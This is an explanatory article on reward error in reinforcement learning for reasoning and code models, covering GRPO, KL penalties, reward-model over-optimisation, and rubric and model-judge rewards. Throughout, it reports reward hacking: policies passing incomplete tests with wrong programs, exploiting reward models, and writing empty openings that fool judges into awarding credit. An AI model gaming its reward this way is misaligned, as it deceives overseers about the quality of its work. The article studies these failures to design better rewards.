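# Reward error in reinforcement learning for reasoning and code: choosing, checking and correcting the reward

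## How reinforcement learning trains a reasoning model, and where its reward comes from

In reinforcement learning for reasoning and code, a language model writes many attempts at a problem, a procedure gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Reward error is the difference between the reward used in training and the reward the designer would have given after examining the attempt carefully. This error matters because training has no other way to distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

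According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the first models to succeed with this training were OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025). The clearest early demonstration was R1-Zero, a sibling of R1 that had no human-written solutions to imitate. DeepSeek-AI (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The reward came from checking final answers, running test cases and enforcing an output format.

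### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the next action. Here, each action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In each training step, the policy generates several complete attempts, or rollouts, for each prompt in a batch. The rollouts differ because the policy picks tokens partly at random. Each of R1-Zero's training steps used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, or 512 rollouts in all. A scoring procedure then gives every rollout a reward, often 1 or 0.

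Most open reasoning models turn those rewards into an update with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's own average as the expectation. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

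$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

where μ is the mean of the group's rewards and s is their standard deviation. Comparing a rollout only with others for the same prompt takes the prompt's difficulty out of the score. A reward of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard theorem and poor on easy arithmetic, as Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, puts it.

The advantage sets the direction and the size of the update. In its simplest form the change in the weights θ is

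$$\Delta\theta \propto A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where π_θ(y_i | x) is the probability that the policy writes rollout y_i in response to prompt x. The gradient is the direction in which the weights have to move to make that rollout more likely, so a positive advantage makes it more likely and a negative one less. (GRPO also has a clip, which stops the push on a token once its probability has moved a set distance in the wanted direction.) Then the changed policy writes fresh rollouts and the cycle starts again. R1-Zero went through 10,400 steps.

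The update can therefore strengthen only what the policy already writes now and then. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded the model only when it produced one exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which initially produced it about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for about 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. The two models also differ in size, but the researchers also changed the starting probability directly, by fine-tuning models towards or away from the quotation, and the outcome changed accordingly. A loophole in the reward presumably also does little harm until the policy produces outputs that exploit it often enough for the update to reinforce them.

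### One group of four programs

Lambert's textbook includes a small programming task in which the prompt asks for a Python function fib(n) that returns the nth Fibonacci number, with fib(0) = 0 and fib(1) = 1. The reward depends on three tests, which check that fib(0) equals 0, fib(1) equals 1 and fib(10) equals 55. Suppose the policy writes four programs. Program A is correct. Program B returns n when n is 0 or 1, and 55 for everything else. Program C starts the sequence at 1 instead of 0, and program D crashes.

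With a fourth test, fib(5) = 5, only A passes. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Program A gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

With the original three tests, B passes too. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. Training reinforces the wrong program as strongly as the right one, whose advantage has dropped from 1.73 to 1. The formula uses only the rewards, so no step after the tests can correct this error.

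The test harness can also reject a correct program. If it rejects A because of a stray print statement and correctly rejects B, all four rewards are 0. Every reward then equals the group mean, so the group contributes no update. If the harness rejects A and accepts B, B gets an advantage of +1.73 and A gets −0.58, even though A is the correct program.

When rewards are 1 or 0 and a share p of the group passes, each passing rollout gets an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and each failing one gets −√(p/(1−p)). A lone pass among 16 rollouts therefore gets √15, or 3.87, while a pass in an evenly split group gets 1. The larger advantage is good if the lone pass is a real solution to a hard problem, but bad if the problem was too hard for the policy and the pass is something like program B. The hardest prompts are also where a policy produces few real solutions. A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide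 by the standard deviation, which lowers the two advantages to 0.94 and 0.5 and makes the ratio between them much smaller. Lambert notes that this also puts less weight on hard questions where one or two correct answers carry a valuable signal.

### The KL penalty

Most versions of the loop have a second term that holds the policy near a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance. It is the average, over the policy's own rollouts, of the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes a rollout than the reference model does, and it is zero when the two agree. Training then maximises

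$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

with β setting the strength of the penalty. Clay and colleagues give its purpose as preventing reward hacking (behaviour that earns reward in a way the designer would reject) and the loss of fluent language.

The strength of the KL penalty, set by the coefficient β, varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* set it to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty applied only to drift since the last replacement. Lambert reports that many later recipes for reasoning models omit the penalty.

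*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to be careful about that. It derives the loss from training on an imperfect reward instead of the right one, and finds that the effect of the imperfection grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. An experiment in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) also favours keeping a KL term, because without one GRPO collapsed when reward was rare, with error rising over training. Those runs trained models from scratch and measured KL from the policy that had just generated the rollouts, so they bear on the stability of the updates more than on reward error. However, the penalty discourages a move towards program A as much as an equally large move towards program B.

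### Proxy reward, true reward and two kinds of mistake

The proxy reward is the score a training run actually uses. The true reward, which many papers call the gold reward, is the score the designer wants. For code, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) takes the proxy to be the score from the test harness used in training, and the gold reward to be the score from a better test suite that is unavailable during training. The better suite serves as an oracle, a trusted check that is often too expensive to run on every rollout, though it could also have gaps.

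The designer decides what counts as the true reward. A rollout that reaches the correct answer, 77, through two errors that cancel out deserves full reward if the designer wants correct final answers, but none if the designer wants valid reasoning. In the second case, *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, would class any reward the rollout gets as an error.

A verifier is any procedure that accepts or rejects a response, and it can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier accepts, such as program B under the three tests. A false negative is a correct response that it rejects, as when a checker compares strings and turns down "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". With r* for the true reward and r̃ for the proxy, the two error rates are

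$$\rho^+ = P(\tilde r = 1 \mid r^* = 0), \qquad \rho^- = P(\tilde r = 0 \mid r^* = 1)$$

Youden's index, J, is 1 minus the sum of the verifier's false positive and false negative rates. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that a verifier accepts, so even when it is low, many of the accepted responses can be wrong. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct response and 5% of wrong ones. If the policy solves half its problems, the verifier accepts 500 correct rollouts and 25 wrong ones out of 1,000. If the policy solves only 5% of them, the verifier accepts 50 correct rollouts and about 48 wrong ones, so nearly half of the rollouts that training reinforces are wrong.

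### Where the reward comes from

Before the current wave of reasoning models, the reward usually came from a reward model, a neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses to predict how good a response is. The network scores each response, and training treats the difference between two scores as a prediction of which response people prefer. Under the common Bradley–Terry formula, scores of 3.0 and 1.2 mean an 86% chance that people prefer the first response. A reward model suits requests that have no definitive answer and call for clarity and helpfulness, such as Lambert's example of explaining opportunity cost. Sometimes a model makes the choices instead of people. For R1's helpfulness reward, DeepSeek had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judge each pair four times, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. A reward model also has to score text that wasn't in its training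 data, and more of it as the policy changes. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) attributes this difficulty to the enormous number of possible token sequences.

A model judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade responses, without preference training for that task. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini as the judge to train a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, sampling 16 responses per prompt. In one version, the judge scored each response from 1 to 10, and the score was rescaled to between 0 and 1. In another, the judge graded each response against a checklist written for that prompt, and the reward was the weight of the satisfied items divided by the total weight. Essential items had a weight of 1.0, important items 0.7 and optional items 0.3. If a checklist has one item of each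 kind, a response that satisfies the essential and optional items but misses the important one scores 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65.

Judges are most useful for open-ended reasoning tasks, where no short answer or test can settle whether a response is good. Medical advice, for instance, can take several sound forms, and it can be accurate but incomplete. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes success on open-ended tasks as ambiguous and multidimensional. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, states that programmed checks cannot evaluate the vast majority of real-world tasks.

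Where a programmed check is possible, it can supply the reward without a learned model. For mathematics, a few lines of code extract the final answer and compare it with the key. For programs, the check runs the code against tests and gives 1 if all of them pass, or in some setups partial credit for the share that pass. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert, who helped coin the term, recalls that they first meant to say "ground truth" rewards. "Verifiable" fits code better, because a problem can have many correct programs rather than a single true answer to compare against. His claim that models in these domains are robust to over-optimisation (training past the point where a rising proxy reward still raises the true one) is too strong as a general rule. His own three tests let program B through, and Gupta and Joshi collect training runs in which policies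 exploited gaps in their checks.

The rewards described so far are outcome rewards, which score the finished answer or program as a whole. In GRPO every step of a rollout then gets the same advantage, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out, so training discourages sound steps in a failed proof and reinforces mistakes in one that happens to succeed. A process reward scores each step separately, using a process reward model (PRM). *DeepSeekMath* used such scores in GRPO by normalising them across the whole group and giving each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. If three steps have normalised scores of +1, −1 and +0.5, their tokens get +0.5, −0.5 and +0.5 respectively. This signal is finer, but it comes from an additional learned model that can make errors at any step.

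A single training run can draw on several of these sources. R1's final stage of reinforcement learning used rule-based checks for mathematics, code and logic, and reward models for general requests. DeepSeek-AI did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks, whether to score outcomes or steps, because it had seen policies hack them in large-scale training. It added the preference-based reward for general requests only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training against it risked reward hacking.

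## What happens when a learned reward model is optimised too hard

DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of R1's reasoning training because it had seen policies hack them. The usual pattern is over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score and the real quality of the responses rise together at first, but later only the score keeps rising. Researchers have studied this turning point mostly on chat requests, summaries and stories, where no answer key or test suite can supply the reward.

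### Fitting a reward model to pairwise choices

A reward model is usually a language model with an added output layer that produces a single number, r(x, y), for response y to prompt x. Written out, the Bradley–Terry formula for the chance that people prefer the first of two responses is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Fitting adjusts the reward model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one, that means minimising

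$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained their reward models with this loss in *RewardBench 2*. If two responses score 3.0 and 1.2, the pair adds 0.15 to the loss when people chose the first and 1.95 when they chose the second, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly affect the fit most.

The loss is computed only on the responses in the dataset, so the reward model's scores for any other response are extrapolated. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. If longer answers are better throughout the dataset, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, because the dataset has no comparisons of much longer answers to correct it. The error has little effect while the policy rarely writes such answers, but training makes them more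 common because they score well. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general process, in which optimisation pushes the policy into regions that the reward model's data barely covered, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

Random error causes a milder problem, even on familiar responses. Picking the highest of many noisy scores favours responses whose noise happened to be positive. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that the true reward then rises by only a fraction of the rise in the proxy. That fraction is the variance of the true reward divided by the sum of the two variances, so if the variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. The true reward never falls under this model, so when it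 falls in an experiment, there must be some other kind of error, such as the one about length.

### Measuring the turning point

Finding where the true reward peaks takes far more preference labels than researchers can afford to buy from people. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs, and also varied the amount of training data. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's score from the gold model.

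They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The policy's weights don't change, so n is a direct measure of optimisation pressure, and it converts to a KL divergence from the original policy:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. 1,000 samples come to about 5.9 nats and 60,000 to about 10. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO, without a KL penalty in most runs.

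Under both methods the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants fitted to the results, the curves were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constant a describes the initial gain, and b describes how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

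A worked example with invented constants, a = 1 and b = 0.2, shows the shape of the best-of-n curve.

| Samples (n) | KL (nats) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

The true reward peaks at d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or about 1,400 samples. The first ten samples bring most of the gain, and the curve is nearly flat around the peak. The true reward falls back to zero at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion samples. Nobody would draw that many, so with these constants best-of-n could waste a lot of computation but do little damage.

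Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, but eventually reached a higher peak. A KL limit that works for one method is therefore a poor guide for the other. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score.

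### What moves the peak

Larger proxies had a smaller b. In the best-of-n formula the peak lies at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b), so halving b doubles both. More data also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many comparisons improved the results substantially, whereas making four passes over the same ones gave no improvement. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it was better to begin with, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

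The KL penalty kept the policy from moving as far, but surprisingly, the gold score at any given KL was the same with or without it. In these runs, the penalty worked like stopping early. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL without measurably raising the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. Because their setup relies on a gold model, it also leaves out errors that arise when people's labels don't match what they want.

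They found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. In their model the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, no method can raise the expected true reward by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

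where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The K in the formula limits how far the policy can move towards good responses. The other term limits how well anyone can know which responses are good. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of m draws from a normal distribution lies only about σ√(2 log m) above the average. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation has no information left to use. Ten times as many comparisons raise that ceiling by about 2.3 nats, which is also what ten times as many samples cost in best-of-n.

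Aouad and colleagues tested how peak true reward depends on the number of comparisons, M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward, against 57.1% for a linear fit in M. A linear fit in log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. Over this range of comparisons, √(log M) rises by only 40%. The tests selected or reweighted up to 8,192 responses per prompt from a fixed policy and did not train one, so whether the rule holds in reinforcement learning is still open.

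### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and fits the policy straight to the preference pairs. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss, but replaces the score r(x, y) with

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

so a response counts as good to the extent that the policy has made it more probable than the reference model does. A smaller β lets the policy move further. One might hope that removing the reward model also removes over-optimisation, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same hump. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods (IPO and SLiC) at seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written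 ones. Runs with loose constraints often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO.

The formula from the 2022 reinforcement learning experiments fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the data are better evidence that win rate rises and then falls than that the formula's logarithmic term is correct.

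Rafailov and colleagues argue that the problem arises because a finite set of preferences only weakly constrains the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and one person preferred the first to the second while another preferred the second to the first. A policy that splits its probability evenly between those two minimises the DPO loss, but so does a policy that puts all its probability on the third response, which nobody compared with anything. With a separate reward model, an unjustified score for the third response does harm only if the policy produces that response, whereas DPO can move probability to it directly.

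### When a better reward model trains a worse policy

A generative reward model is a language model that writes its verdict on two responses as text. Some versions reason at length before answering, which usually raises their accuracy on a fixed test set. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) examined whether reasoning also leads to better policies. They trained a 32-billion-parameter reference model on votes for Reddit stories, then used its labels on pairs of stories to train smaller reward models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained one version of each to answer immediately, using supervised fine-tuning, and another to reason first, using GRPO. Each reward model then chose between two fresh stories per prompt, and a policy learned from those choices through DPO.

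The reasoning versions agreed with the reference more often at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the versions that answered immediately received the highest ratings from the reference. In one experiment, a policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model peaked at a rating of 803 and then fell to 501. By that stage of training, a policy guided by the same model without preference training had reached 542. Within a single training run for a reasoning reward model, the checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy also trained a better policy than the later one with 82.3%.

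The evidence for a reversal is weaker than the seven-out-of-eight result suggests. The two versions differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned. The reference also answered immediately, so it may have had the same biases as the reward models that did so too. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare the best stories from two of the settings, it chose the story from the immediate-answer side in 42 of 80 cases, which is nearly even. In one highly rated batch, 94% of the stories opened with the same line, which suggests that the reference misses some flaws. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that higher test accuracy leads to better training results, but much less reason to avoid reasoning in reward models.

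It also shows that a constraint can be too tight. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the policy's peak rating from 357 to 1,122, although 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01.

### Why test accuracy predicts training poorly

Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the better response higher. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy, and reward models with similar accuracy produced quite different policies. For DPO and related methods, Rafailov and colleagues found no relationship between accuracy and policy quality among models of the same size.

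Part of the explanation is that the test responses come from other models. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model entirely on responses from a public dataset in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* It ranked 76.2% of pairs from that dataset correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy it was meant to train. Another, trained entirely on the policy's own responses, ranked 63.0% of the dataset pairs and 66.0% of the policy's pairs correctly. The first model would score much higher on a public benchmark, but reward models like it were less effective for training and tended to cause reward hacking. This is also a reason to collect new comparisons as the policy changes.

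Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. If a reward model gives almost the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, the policy gets almost no signal, even when every ranking is right. Razin and colleagues measure this spread as the variance of the reward over the policy's own responses. They prove a lower bound on the time needed to reach a given improvement. The bound grows with the inverse cube root of the variance, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the bound. They also built a reward model with perfect accuracy and very small gaps between scores. Training on it raised the true reward more slowly than training on models with far lower accuracy.

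Across their small set of reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts. Accuracy on the public dataset had a correlation of −0.51, though the negative sign owes something to the deliberately flattened model. A combination of variance and accuracy did best, at 0.94. Accuracy became more important as training continued, because gains from the less accurate models levelled off sooner and could reverse. (GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which should cancel a uniform shrinking of the gaps, but the paper reports that its conclusions hold for GRPO too.)

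Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. This fits the results of Malik and colleagues, whose benchmark tests whether reward models can pick the one correct response out of four. Benchmark scores correlated strongly with best-of-n performance but predicted the results of PPO training less reliably. A high-scoring reward model could produce a poor policy if it came from a different model lineage than the policy.

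Finally, average accuracy on test pairs can hide rare errors that optimisation selects for. Suppose one response in a thousand contains a flaw that earns it an undeserved top score. Only 0.2% of random pairs include such a response, so the flaw hardly affects test accuracy. Best-of-1,000 sampling, however, produces at least one such response 63% of the time and selects it for its top score. Reinforcement learning would also make the flaw more common with each update.

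The most direct test is to train a policy and have people judge it, but this is too expensive to repeat for every candidate reward model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) did this once on a crowdsourcing platform to learn which of 12 cheaper metrics best predicted the outcome. Another approach is to build test pairs around known weaknesses. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) assembled 1,203 pairs of a good response and a "hacked" one with a deliberate flaw, such as a made-up authority or a missing caveat. For the legal and compliance questions, attorneys prepared the good responses and GPT-5-mini rewrote them to add the flaw while keeping the length and structure, so that a reward model could not identify the good response by its length.

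On the 967 pairs held out for testing, eight open reward models scored the good response above the flawed one between 67.5% and 84.1% of the time on average, where chance is 50%. A single model's accuracy could vary widely by type of flaw. GRM-Llama-3.2, with 3 billion parameters, was right on every pair for one type but on only 21.4% of the pairs where the flawed response had dropped its caveats. Larger models were not always more accurate, as a 20-billion-parameter model averaged 79.9% and one with 3 billion averaged 82.8%. None of the flawed responses came from a policy trained against these reward models, so the results show weaknesses that a policy could exploit, but not how soon it would do so.

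The results look worse for code and mathematics. Liu and colleagues also tested the reward models on the hard subset of the existing benchmark RM-Bench. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1, which had the best average on the hacked pairs, scored the better response higher in only 32.8% of the code pairs and 36.8% of the mathematics pairs. Training against this model on similar problems would reinforce the worse response about two times in three.

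## Rewarding open-ended reasoning with model judges and rubrics

In the medical data that Gunjal and colleagues assembled for *Rubrics as Rewards*, a typical open-ended question asks the policy how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is about 150, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. A language model has to judge the response to produce the reward, because searching for "150" wouldn't show whether the response recommends that dose or gives a sound reason for it.

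### Turning an answer into a number

With a reference-based judge, the designer gives a language model the question, the reference answer and the policy's response, and asks whether the two answers agree. The reward is 1 if the judge says yes and 0 if it says no. The judge can instead give a rating, which allows partial credit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had judges rate responses from 0 to 9 without a reference. The reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If a judge gives a 7 a probability of 70% and an 8 a probability of 30%, the reward is 7.3, so training can still rank two responses whose most likely rating is 7.

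A rubric is a checklist written for one prompt. In the weighted version, the reward is the weight of the satisfied items divided by the total weight. Besides the essential (1.0), important (0.7) and optional (0.3) items already described, Gunjal and colleagues used "pitfall" items, worth 0.9 for avoiding a known mistake. The bicarbonate rubric has two essential items, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, for a total weight of 5.3. In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. This removes the need to set numerical weights, but the rating doesn't show which criteria earned the reward.

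A designer with a reference answer can also do without a judge and reward the policy for finding the reference probable, an approach that Gupta and Joshi include in their survey. The policy writes its reasoning z for prompt x, the training code appends the reference answer y*, and the policy computes the probability of each of its T tokens. One simple reward is the average:

$$r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, z, y^*_{<t})$$

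Computing this reward takes one extra pass through the policy, and there is no judge model for the policy to exploit. But the reward depends on the exact wording of the reference, and most of that wording carries little information. Suppose the reference has eight tokens, seven of which get a probability of 0.9 regardless of the reasoning. If good reasoning raises the probability of the eighth, the dose, from 0.1 to 0.8, the reward, which is the mean token probability, rises only from 0.80 to 0.89. This reward therefore suits short answers better than explanations.

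Judges take a lot of compute because they read every rollout. Liu and colleagues needed 32 GPUs to run a judge that reasons before scoring, as many as they used to train the policy. Training for 1,200 steps took about 120 hours. Having the judge compare rollouts in pairs made training about six times slower. Using rubrics also requires writing criteria for every prompt. Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o write 7 to 20 per prompt from the reference answers.

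### Two ways for a rubric reward to be wrong

A judging error occurs when the judge applies a criterion wrongly. One item in the bicarbonate rubric requires the response to show the calculation and then note the lower, safer dose. Suppose response X correctly calculates 780 mEq from the patient's data, notes that the acidosis is severe and calls for care, and recommends the full dose. A correct judge gives it 2.0 / 5.3 = 0.38. Response Y skips the calculation, recommends 150 mEq, explains the danger of going faster, and earns 2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49. If the judge awards X that item for the calculation alone, even though X never notes the lower dose, X rises to 0.51 and scores higher than Y.

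The criteria can also leave out something important. If a response meets all seven items and then adds an invented drug interaction, it still scores 1.0, because no item covers false statements in general. A better judge would give the same score, since this one applied every item correctly.

With a weighted sum, points for easy items can also make up for a missed essential one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) therefore considers groups of criteria that earn credit only when a response meets all of them. However, judges often give credit for these groups when the response hasn't earned it.

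### The case for rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and tested it on 1,000 others. The rubric runs in this table used the single overall rating.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, no reference or rubric | 23.9% |
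| Judge's rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer accounts for 7.8 points of the improvement, and turning the reference into a rubric adds another 4.2. A rubric written without a reference did about as well as a reference alone. In a separate comparison, a fixed list of generic criteria did worse than criteria written for each prompt. Rubrics also made smaller judges more useful. Across judges of different sizes, the resulting policies scored 25.0% to 27.9% with rubrics and 22.0% to 25.4% without.

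HealthBench grades with rubrics, which may favour policies trained on rubrics. In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini also supplied the reward and graded the test. GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, is a more independent test, and on it rubric training beat training on plain ratings by 7% in relative terms.

Checklists have also competed well with specialised reward models. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) used them to tune models on preferences. Rubrics can help even when an answer key exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes work in which rubrics penalised faulty reasoning that an answer check would accept, and other work in which combining checks and rubrics worked better than using either alone.

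### Judging errors grow during training

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much judge quality matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with rubrics, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same responses against the same rubrics, so any gap in scores came from the judge. Before training, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the panel's majority on 17% of medical criteria and 24% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B disagreed on 8% in both domains.

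Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share, by weight, of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so most of the policy's apparent gains late in training were false credit. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical questions with GPT-4o-mini, showed about the same rise as the smaller policy.

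This difference would have been hard to predict from an ordinary accuracy test. Against medical experts' labels, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 on macro-F1, a measure that weights passes and fails equally, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2. The three panel models scored between 79.7 and 80.9, so the panel is a useful second opinion but not a clearly better judge than GPT-OSS-120B.

In 36% of 53,447 false credits, the judge gave credit when a response met only part of a compound criterion. In another 35% it treated something unstated as stated, and in the remaining 29% it accepted a related but different claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. Criteria that each require one explicit claim should prevent some of these errors, although splitting a compound criterion also lets a response earn points for only half of what matters.

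### Judges that accept empty answers

Some judges make a much cruder error and accept responses with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, investigated a training run in which responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy was writing only stock openings such as "Thought process:", and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked them correct even though it had the reference answer. The researchers then gave a range of judges ten responses without content, including a blank space and a colon. Averaged over five datasets, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%.

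To make a judge harder to fool, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these as wrong. They added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the whole set. Its average false-positive rate on the ten empty responses fell from 12.6% to 0.1%, but most of that drop came from the ordinary examples, which alone brought the rate down to 1.1%. The truncated solutions made more difference to the worst-case rate, lowering it from 11.5% to 2.9%. On normal answers, the judge agreed with GPT-4o as often as one trained without the truncated solutions.

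A simpler fix is to remove the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the response and the reference. This cut Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote was unreliable, and made the 7-billion-parameter model worse.

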